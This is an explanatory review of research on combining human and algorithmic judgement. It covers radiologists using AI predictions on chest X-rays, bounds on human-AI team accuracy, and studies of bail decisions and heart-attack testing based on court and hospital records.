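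The gain also depends on what the AI shares. The 97.9 in the first table is the lowest expected squared error a person can reach when the AI shares only its estimate. If the AI instead pointed out its one new clue, the person would have nine clues and an expected squared error of 94.1, nearly tripling the gain from 2.1 to 5.9. The cautious rule that Byun and Wilder propose also isolates what is new. It subtracts the part of the AI's estimate that people could have predicted from their own, and adjusts only for the remainder.

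### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how professionals combine an AI's predictions with their own knowledge. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, to diagnose 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) and the AI's predictions, which were based only on the X-ray.

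Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 different patients, 15 under each of the four combinations. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. For each condition, the radiologists stated a probability that it was present and usually also said whether to treat or follow up. The main results cover two broad conditions, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

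Five other radiologists set the correct answers. Judged against those answers, the AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the participants. A statistical combination of a radiologist's probability and the AI's would have outperformed 86% of them, so using both could have improved accuracy.

Clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4.0% closer to the experts' verdicts. The AI's predictions made no significant difference to that distance on average, although the radiologists did not ignore them. Seeing a prediction moved their probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's and slowed them down by about 4%. A randomly assigned bonus for accuracy had no significant effect, which is some evidence against the explanation that they didn't find the effort worthwhile.

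The main findings have stayed the same since Agarwal and colleagues released a version in June 2023, but some of the numbers have changed, including a few after their November 2025 revision.

| Version | Radiologists | Share less accurate than the AI | Improvement from clinical history | Follow-up decisions that matched the experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | 180 | almost two thirds | 4.8% | 69.5% |
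| November 2025 | 227 | 78% | 4.0% | 70.4% |
| August 2026 | 227 | 78% | 4.0% | 73.2% |

The last column counts both kinds of error equally. Judging by their decisions, the radiologists considered a missed condition about twice as bad as a false alarm. So some of their decisions that disagreed with the experts were probably sound, as with the umbrella.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted that a condition was very unlikely, and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. This second pattern is less certain because people's answers vary from one reading to the next. A first answer close to zero has little room to fall, so if it changes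 on a second reading, it is likely to rise, with or without an AI.

The researchers' main measure can also penalize a correct revision, like the absolute penalty for rain forecasts. It is the absolute distance between the stated probability and the experts' verdict, counted as 0 or 1. An uncertain AI prediction could therefore seem harmful when it made radiologists more realistic. But the results were similar when the researchers used the distance from the experts' average probability, which doesn't reward extreme answers in the same way.

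### How the radiologists weighed the AI's predictions

Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of disease by a factor. Taking logarithms turns this into addition, and Agarwal and colleagues use a formula with two adjustable weights:

Log-odds with the AI = b × log of the AI's factor + d × log-odds without the AI

A perfect user has b = d = 1 and calculates the AI's factor after allowing for what they have already seen. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, but the versions that allowed for overlap between the two fitted much worse.

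For example, suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, then sees the AI's estimate of 40%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate raises the chance from 15% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by 3.8. According to the fitted formula, the radiologist would move from 30% to 40%. If the AI's estimate was based only on the same shadow, the radiologist should have stayed at 30%.

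If giving the AI too little weight were someone's only mistake, it could not make their decisions worse than they were without the AI. A radiologist who moves only part of the way in the right direction will change a decision only when a perfect user would change it too. Giving the AI too little weight can even compensate for neglecting the overlap between its information and the human's. In the first house-price example, someone who treats the estimates as independent but counts the AI's clues at a quarter of their value has an expected squared error of 98.3, close to the best possible 97.9.

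But a lower weight can't correct a revision that goes in the wrong direction. The next table groups the radiologists' assessments by how neglecting the overlap would affect the revision. Negative numbers mean the AI brought the probabilities closer to the experts' verdicts.

| Revision if the overlap is neglected | Share of assessments | Observed change in distance | Estimated change for a perfect user |
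| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed gains and losses almost cancel out, averaging +0.002. A perfect user would have improved by 0.077, about a third of the radiologists' average distance of 0.22. The 0.077 estimate comes from a trained predictor and, as with the law-school questions, could be too high if the training and test data both included readings of the same patient.

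It is also debatable whether the radiologists made a mistake, given what they knew. They received figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its output, but to weigh its predictions correctly, they also needed to know how its errors related to their own. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, the shortfall may therefore reflect missing information as well as poor reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken understanding of the AI.

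### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and the AI should mostly decide cases separately. They design a rule that uses the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI, to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or to one who does. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10, count a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition, and try different dollar values for a miss.

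For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should decide 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI gives the condition a very low probability, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its prediction. When the prediction is uncertain, seeing it tends to make the radiologist's decision worse. If radiologists used the predictions perfectly, they should see them in far more cases, though even at $10,000 per miss the AI should still decide 21% of cases alone to save time.

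The rule therefore depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether training or experience would correct them. The rule is also the same for all radiologists, although 48% of them did better with the AI. Radiologists who knew the rule could also infer that any case they received was difficult for the AI, which might change how they read it.

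### Labels set by experts

The study has no realised outcomes. Most chest conditions have no definitive test. For example, only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can show that a heart is enlarged. Where tests exist, doctors order them for only some patients, partly because of what the radiologist reported. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. They counted a condition as present if the probabilities the specialists gave averaged above 50%.

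An expert-set label is available for every patient, unlike an outcome observed later, such as the blood tests in the chest X-ray reanalysis. It also depends less on luck, because the experts judge from what was known when the X-ray was taken. In that respect it is closer to a benchmark of the best use of the available information. But the 50% cut-off adds some arbitrariness, since an average of 51% counts as a definite yes. In about 30% of cases, the average was not statistically distinguishable from 50%.

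Experts can also share a mistake, which makes a label based on their opinions wrong. A participant who notices something all five missed then loses credit for it. The benefit of clinical history is open to a similar doubt. The specialists had seen the history, so participants who also saw it would probably agree with them more often, even if it didn't help anyone detect disease better.

The AI's ranking depends heavily on which experts' labels are used to judge accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the specialists' labels with the consensus of the other participants who had seen the clinical history, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of radiologists, down from 78%. The two sets of labels agreed in 89% of cases. Neither set is neutral, because participants may share habits that make them agree with one another. The AI's predictions did not help on average under either set, so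 that finding is more reliable than the claim that the AI outperformed most radiologists.

### Bounds based on answers and confidence

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives conditions for complementary performance and concludes that it can arise only when teams resolve disagreements in favour of whichever side is right. This can't mean every disagreement, because the flawless decision-maker in the example of 100 disagreements resolved 28 of them wrongly and still did better than either side alone.

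Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), a different group from the Guo and colleagues of earlier sections, make a stronger claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* They argue that complementary performance is impossible once the human's and the AI's errors are too strongly correlated. In their model, each side gives a yes-or-no answer with a level of confidence. The confidence reflects an internal strength of evidence that is normally distributed, with a higher average when the true answer is yes. The error correlation measures how far the two sides make errors on the same cases.

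Their theorem states that a team can beat its better member only if the error correlation is below a threshold. When both sides have the same accuracy, a, their formula for the threshold is a²/(1 − a), which equals 0.5 at an accuracy of 50%. They describe the formula as exact only near that level, where the threshold roughly equals the accuracy, but they also say that two sides with 80% accuracy need an error correlation below 0.8. At 80%, the formula gives 3.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. They also write that nearly perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors, although a threshold equal to the accuracy would be close to 1 for such partners.

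The impossibility claim has a more basic problem. When two equally accurate sides disagree, each is right half the time. If the more confident one is right more often than that, following it beats either side alone. Under the usual assumption that the two sides' evidence is jointly normal, this holds for any correlation below 1. If both are right 80% of the time, following the more confident side gives:

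| Error correlation | Team accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 82.4% |
| 0.8 | 80.2% |

The gain shrinks steadily as the errors become more correlated, but it does not vanish at any threshold. Another of the paper's formulas gives an accuracy of 97.7% when the errors are independent. That is also impossible for a team that chooses between the two answers, because both answers would be wrong in 4% of cases.

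Guo, Wu and Yiu tested their predictions on two collections of images that both people and AI models had classified. The larger, ImageNet-16H, has 1,200 images in 16 categories. The correlation between predicted and observed team accuracy was 0.94 for ImageNet-16H and 0.91 for the smaller collection. Teams gained an average of 4.2 points when the error correlation was below the threshold. When it was above, they gained 0.3 points, which was not significantly different from zero. These results fit a gain that shrinks steadily as error correlation rises at least as well as they fit a threshold above which no gain is possible. The sample size is also puzzling, because the paper reports 4,000 human-AI pairs in the larger collection, but pairing each of its 145 participants with each of its 20 models would give only 2,900.

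Even if correct, a bound of this kind covers only rules that use the two answers and their confidence levels, and Guo, Wu and Yiu exclude discussions in which people and AI arrive at new answers. A team that used all the available information might therefore exceed the bound. In the example of 100 disagreements, a rule based only on the two answers would miss the eight points gained by telling routine cases from unusual ones.

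## Judges and doctors: evidence from records of real decisions

In the experiment with 227 radiologists, the researchers controlled what each participant saw and had experts label every case. Analysts who study real decisions have to rely on court and hospital records. These cover far more cases, and the decisions had real consequences, but the records are incomplete. Judges hear defendants speak and doctors see how ill patients look, but they don't write all of it down. The analyst also doesn't know exactly what the judge or doctor was trying to achieve. The outcome is often missing too, because it depended on the decision.

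### Decisions that depend on a prediction

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to study such decisions. They contrasted a person in a drought who is thinking of paying for a rain dance, and so needs to know whether dancing causes rain, with a person who sees clouds and is thinking of taking an umbrella. The second person needs only a good forecast, because an umbrella has no effect on the rain. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many important decisions are of this second kind, and that an algorithm trained on past records can show how good the forecast could have been.

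The researchers' main example was hip and knee replacement. Recovery is long and painful, so a patient who dies within months goes through much of the pain and gets little of the benefit. They used insurance claims from before each operation to predict which patients would die within the year. They judged each decision to operate by whether the patient, based on those claims, was unlikely to live long enough to benefit, so a death that nobody could have foreseen did not count against the decision.

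This applies the rational benchmark to real records, but the signal leaves out anything the surgeon learned from meeting the patient that no one recorded.

### Selective labels

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering missing outcomes while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. The company's records showed repayment only for loans that an officer had approved. D'Amour could therefore check whether a borrower had defaulted when the AI would have refused a loan that the officer approved, but not when the AI would have approved a loan that the officer refused. Researchers call outcomes that are observed only after certain decisions "selective labels", a term that D'Amour traces to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

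An analyst who fills the gap by assuming that people with the same record behave alike can make large errors. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 80 who make a good impression, and 10% of them miss their court date. Half of the 20 whom the judge detains would have missed theirs. An analyst who applies the 10% rate to everyone will estimate that releasing those 20 would have led to two more missed court dates, when it would have led to ten, and will wrongly conclude that the judge had no reason to detain them.

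### Bail in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied New York City judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using data on arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) later reanalysed the same records in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* and counted 1,460,462 cases, of which 758,027 required a decision about release. Judges released nearly three quarters of the defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court.

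The main outcome was failure to appear in court, because state law required judges to consider only that risk. The algorithm predicted it from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates. It did not use race or sex. Judges released about half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

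Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with judges, despite the missing outcomes, by using differences in how lenient the judges were. Within a courtroom and shift, cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient and a strict judge each hear 100 cases, and the lenient judge releases 90 people. The algorithm detains the ten of those 90 with the highest predicted risk, seven of whom had missed court after their release.

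| | Released | Missed court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge's releases without the algorithm's ten | 80 | 11 |

The last two rows have the same number of releases, but the algorithm's choice of whom else to detain leads to three fewer missed court dates. The analyst knows every outcome in the table because the algorithm detains only people whom a judge released.

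Kleinberg and colleagues found gains of this kind when they compared the algorithm with New York's stricter judges. Their best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm made every decision. The algorithm could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or detained up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures to appear. These figures rest on a stronger assumption than the comparison in the table. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained, and the researchers had to assume that those people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

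The comparison between lenient and strict judges has a weakness too. The lenient judge had already detained ten people before the algorithm was applied. If lenient judges are better at reading defendants in court, the comparison attributes their skill to the algorithm. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a method that avoids pooling judges in this way. According to Rambachan, the conclusions of Kleinberg and colleagues about judges' decisions require that all judges have the same goals, that these goals don't vary with the kind of defendant, and that all judges have equally good private information.

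### Private information and unmeasured goals

A judge with private information can do better than the best score an analyst can calculate. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 30 of them would miss court if released. Each missed court date adds two penalty points, and each detention of someone who would have appeared adds one. In court, the judge learns that half of the defendants have a relative who will bring them to their hearings. Of these defendants, 10% would miss court if released, compared with 50% of the others.

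| Policy | Missed court dates | Needless detentions | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release everyone | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Detain everyone | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Release only those with a relative | 5 | 25 | 35 |

An analyst who has only the records will calculate that nobody can lose fewer than 60 points, yet the judge loses 35. The analyst may also be puzzled that, among people who look identical in the records, the judge released half and detained the other half, apparently at random.

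Beating the analyst's benchmark doesn't prove that a judge decided well either. If the judge also released a random half of the people without a relative, the loss would average 47.5 points. That is still well below 60, even though the judge wasted part of the advantage.

Kleinberg and colleagues found some evidence that New York's judges did not, on average, gain from what they saw in court. They trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts. Releasing the people it rated most likely to be released led to better results than the judges' actual decisions. If the judges had mostly used their private information well, their departures from these predictions should have improved the results. Whatever moved them in court, such as a defendant's manner or their own mood, seems to have done more harm than good overall, though some judges may well have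 used what they saw better than others.

Researchers can also misjudge a decision by overlooking some of the judge's goals. Suppose a judge releases a mother charged with shoplifting, who has a 45% chance of missing court, and detains a man charged with assault, who has a 35% chance. This is a mistake if the judge cares only about court attendance, but it may be right if the judge also cares about violence or about what would happen to the children. Kleinberg and colleagues call the error of ignoring such goals omitted-payoff bias. They checked that the algorithm could reduce several kinds of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in detention. These checks cover only the goals that the researchers thought of and could measure.

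### Rambachan's test

Rambachan tests whether any set of goals and private information could justify a judge's decisions, without specifying either. If no allowed combination could, he says the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

The analyst first decides which characteristics may affect a judge's goals. For instance, the analyst may allow a judge to be more lenient with young defendants than with older ones. Other recorded facts, such as earlier missed court dates, may then affect only the judge's estimate of the risk. Within each age group, a consistent judge therefore releases defendants whose risk seems to be below a single threshold and detains those whose risk seems to be above it. The threshold can be at any level, because it depends on how bad the judge considers each kind of error.

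Next, the analyst divides the defendants in that age group by their recorded risk and looks at how the judge treated each division. Here are some invented figures for one judge:

| | Heard | Released | Released and missed court | Detained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low recorded risk | 100 | 80 | 4 (5%) | 20 |
| High recorded risk | 100 | 60 | 27 (45%) | 40 |

The analyst can then use lenient judges' decisions to set an upper limit on how many of the 20 low-risk detainees would have missed court. Suppose lenient judges released 95 of 100 comparable low-risk defendants, and five of those released missed court. Even if all five defendants they detained would also have missed court, the total would be ten in 100. Four of the people this judge released missed court, so at most six of the 20 detainees, or 30%, would have done so.

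Now the analyst looks for a threshold that fits. The high-risk people the judge released missed court 45% of the time. If the judge's estimates were accurate, at least some of these people had an estimated risk of 45% or more, so the threshold is at least 45%. But the low-risk detainees had an average risk of at most 30%, so the threshold can't be above 30%. No threshold satisfies both conditions. Private information can't explain the decisions either, because no more than six of the 20 detainees would have missed their court date, whatever the judge learned about them in court.

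In general, a judge passes if, among defendants who are alike in every way that may affect the judge's goals:

highest rate of missed court dates in any released group ≤ lowest upper limit for any detained group

Rambachan proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a large class of goals, in which releasing a person who misses court and detaining one who would have appeared each count as a loss to the judge. A judge who meets the condition may still be deciding badly, because meeting it only means that some explanation for the decisions remains possible.

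The test needs both of its assumptions. If every recorded fact could affect a judge's goals, each group could have its own threshold, and almost any pattern of decisions would be justifiable. If there were no upper limit on the share of detainees who would have missed court, the analyst could never rule out that the judge had known all of them would.

### What the test found in New York

Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, 243,118 in total. They trained an algorithm on people whom other judges had released and used its predictions to sort the defendants into ten levels of risk. Grouping the defendants by every recorded fact would have left about four cases per group, too few to estimate anything.

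| What may affect the judge's goals | Judges who fail, each tested separately | Judges who fail after correction for testing 25 judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No characteristics | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

Rambachan's main finding is that at least 20% of judges, or five of these 25, make systematic prediction mistakes. The finding applies to the city's busiest judges before New York reformed its bail rules in 2019. The true number could be much higher, because the correction for repeated testing is strict and a judge who passes the test may still make mistakes.

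The last row is surprising because giving judges more freedom in their goals should make their decisions easier to justify. The likely reason is that the researchers formed the ten risk levels separately for each combination of characteristics, and these finer groups could expose more inconsistencies. The share of judges who fail therefore depends partly on how the analyst groups the cases.

The choice of outcome matters even more. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct, at least 64% of the judges failed. When they treated missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime as separate outcomes, and let each judge weigh them in any way, at least 20% failed. Many decisions that look like mistakes when all misconduct counts equally are consistent with a judge who fears some kinds more than others.

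The decisions of the judges who failed implied that they saw too little difference between the least and most risky defendants. The largest inconsistencies always involved defendants, mostly Black, in the two lowest or two highest of the ten risk levels. When the researchers tested only the middle six levels, every judge passed.

Rambachan estimated the effect of replacing these judges with an algorithm under the worst assumptions about missing outcomes that the data allowed. Replacing their decisions only at the extremes of risk did at least as well as the judges for every weighting of the two errors that he tried, and up to 20% better. Replacing all of their decisions could be up to 25% worse for some weightings. The judges' private information may have been useful in the middle range of risk, but the uncertainty about missing outcomes could also explain this result.

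Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that the test could still give wrong results when a judge's goals depend on unrecorded facts. Suppose the defendants whom a judge releases from the high-risk group are mostly single parents, who often miss court because they can't find childcare. The judge may know this and release them anyway for the sake of their children. The test would count these releases as prediction mistakes, although the judge predicted correctly and made a choice that many people would support. A judge can fail the test for this reason only if the unrecorded fact raises the risk and also makes detention seem worse, or lowers the risk and makes detention seem less bad. This is a narrower problem than unmeasured goals in general, but nobody can rule it out with these data.

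### Testing for heart attack

Doctors in emergency departments make a similar decision when they choose which patients to test for a heart attack. Symptoms such as chest pain, nausea and trouble breathing have many causes, and the quick tests are often inconclusive. A stress test or a catheterisation gives a clearer answer but costs more. Mullainathan (2021) says in *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine* that 10% to 20% of heart attacks are fatal and that treatment roughly halves deaths and complications, so missing one is a serious error.

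Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained an algorithm to predict a patient's risk of heart attack from some of the information the doctor had, and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whether to test. They found that doctors erred both by testing patients with a predictably low risk, who did not benefit, and by not testing others with a predictably high risk, some of whom later suffered serious harm.

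The evidence for over-testing is stronger. A doctor who tests a patient with a low recorded risk may have noticed something worrying that isn't in the record, but the test shows whether the worry was justified. If doctors were good at picking out the sick patients in this group, many of their tests would be positive. When nearly all of them are negative, the doctors' private information can't have been very useful in those cases.

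Under-testing is harder to establish because nobody knows what a test would have shown in a patient who never had one. A patient the algorithm rated as high-risk may have looked well to an experienced doctor. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used actual health outcomes to check whether the doctors had known better than the algorithm. If untested patients with a high predicted risk often have a heart attack or die soon afterwards, the doctors probably had no reassuring information that the algorithm lacked.

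Even this leaves room for an unmeasured goal. A doctor may decide not to test a very frail patient who couldn't survive the treatment. That patient is also likely to die soon, so a sound decision would look like a missed heart attack. A natural experiment helps here, because doctors test more patients on some hospital shifts than on others, and patients don't choose their shift on that basis. If high-risk patients do better when they arrive on a shift with more testing, testing would have helped some of those who went without. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that this comparison confirmed their findings.

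If hospitals earn money from each test, doctors have a reason to test too many patients, and if tests are scarce, they have a reason to test too few. Neither reason easily explains why they would test low-risk patients while leaving high-risk ones untested, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute much of the problem to errors of judgment. They suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to symptoms that are striking or typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. They offer this explanation tentatively, but if doctors do choose the wrong patients, a policy that simply rewards them for testing less will eliminate some of the tests that patients most need.

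*X-Raying Experts* (Shreekumar, 2025) compares radiologists' chest X-ray reports with an algorithm's predictions to look for predictable mistakes. The method suits radiology in that the records include the image the radiologist read, though they may not include the radiologist's other information, such as a phone call from the treating doctor.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

These studies of judges and doctors compare people with an algorithm that never advised them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment in which the algorithm did give advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge also received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal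 history, along with a recommendation. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests and uses new criminal activity as its main outcome.

Here too, some of the outcomes that matter are missing. Ben-Michael and colleagues call it an error if the judge releases someone who then commits a new offence, or requires bail from someone who would not have offended if released. They can count the first kind of error but not the second. They can still measure whether the tool changed the total number of errors, as this invented example with 1,000 arrests in each group shows.

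| | Judge alone | Judge with tool | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released, offended | 140 | 150 | +10 |
| Released, did not offend | 560 | 570 | +10 |
| Bail, would have offended if released | unknown | unknown | −10 |
| Bail, would not have offended if released | unknown | unknown | −10 |

Because assignment was random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released. If the judge releases ten more of them with the tool, ten fewer face bail unnecessarily. In the example, the tool adds ten errors of the first kind and removes ten of the second, so the total number of errors stays the same. The researchers can work this out without knowing how many people in either group faced bail unnecessarily. They must assume that the tool affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which is plausible if defendants don't know whether the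 judge saw it.

In the real data, the tool did not significantly change the judge's rate of either kind of error. The judge did pay some attention to it, agreeing with its recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often when able to see them. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise but warn that their data were interim and covered about 40% of the cases in the trial.

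### The tool on its own

The experiment had no group in which the tool decided alone, so the tool's error rate is harder to compare with the judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst case for the tool. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, the tool recommends bail for 200 people whom the judge released, 40 of whom offended. Following the tool would have prevented those 40 errors but required bail unnecessarily from the other 160 people, a net increase of 120 errors. Suppose the tool also recommends release for 40 people from whom the judge required bail. If all 40 would have offended, the tool makes 40 more errors than the judge in these cases, and if none would have, it makes 40 fewer. In total, the tool therefore makes between 80 and 160 more errors than the judge.

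This calculation needs no assumption about what the judge knew. It works best when the judge rarely requires bail against the tool's advice, as in Dane County. The judge's decisions there differed from the tool's recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases, and the recommendations were usually harsher.

The tool alone would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the tool's decisions are less accurate, but this depends on how bad each kind of error is. Across all defendants, the judge's decisions were clearly better only if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then offends. If the two errors are equally bad, it is unclear from the data whose decisions were better. The tool's decisions were not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The researchers also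 had Llama 3, a language model from 2024, decide from the same few facts. It was also harsher than the judge, but its results are a poor guide to what current models could do with a full case file.

An algorithm did better than judges in New York and no better in Wisconsin, but the two studies compare different things. Kleinberg and colleagues compared which defendants the judges and the algorithm would detain if both detained the same number. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a tool's actual recommendations, which called for bail much more often than the judge did. A score can rank people well and still lead to many unnecessary bail decisions if the rule that turns scores into recommendations is too strict. The tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, also used far less information than the New York algorithm, and the judge there had a hearing to learn from.

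### When researchers have the whole file

In a similar trial in Utah, judges made their first decision from paper files, without a hearing. They saw the charges, a police officer's short sworn account of the arrest, any criminal history they looked up online and, in randomly selected cases, the same risk tool. For *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) obtained all of these materials, so the judges had almost no information that the researchers lacked. The researchers can therefore compare people who looked alike to the judge but received different decisions.

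They needed that advantage because the method used in Wisconsin would have been useless here. Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool. They imposed cash bail despite its recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the tool, and in 46.1% when they did. Under D'Amour's simplified formula for a comparison with one group of judges, the range of possible differences in error rates is twice that share when both types of error count equally. Even for the judges who saw the tool, the range would be 92 percentage points wide.

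Having the whole file does not reveal what a judge wants, however. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts only what would happen without an intervention. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of being arrested again if released without bail. Cash bail would lower this to 10% for the first and leave it at 40% for the second. If a new arrest costs one point and imposing bail costs 0.2, the expected losses are:

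| | Release | Cash bail | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First defendant | 0.4 | 0.3 | Cash bail |
| Second defendant | 0.4 | 0.6 | Release |

A judge is right to treat the two defendants differently, but an analyst who knows only their risk if released will find the decisions inconsistent. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their way of counting errors in the Wisconsin study has the same limitation. If the second defendant offends after release, they count the release as an error, even though bail would not have lowered the risk.

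Imai and colleagues therefore let the payoff depend on what would happen under each decision. It can also include regret, for example over imposing bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. They calculate how the judges alone, the judges with the tool and the tool alone perform under several ways of weighing these things, without claiming to know how Utah's judges weigh them.
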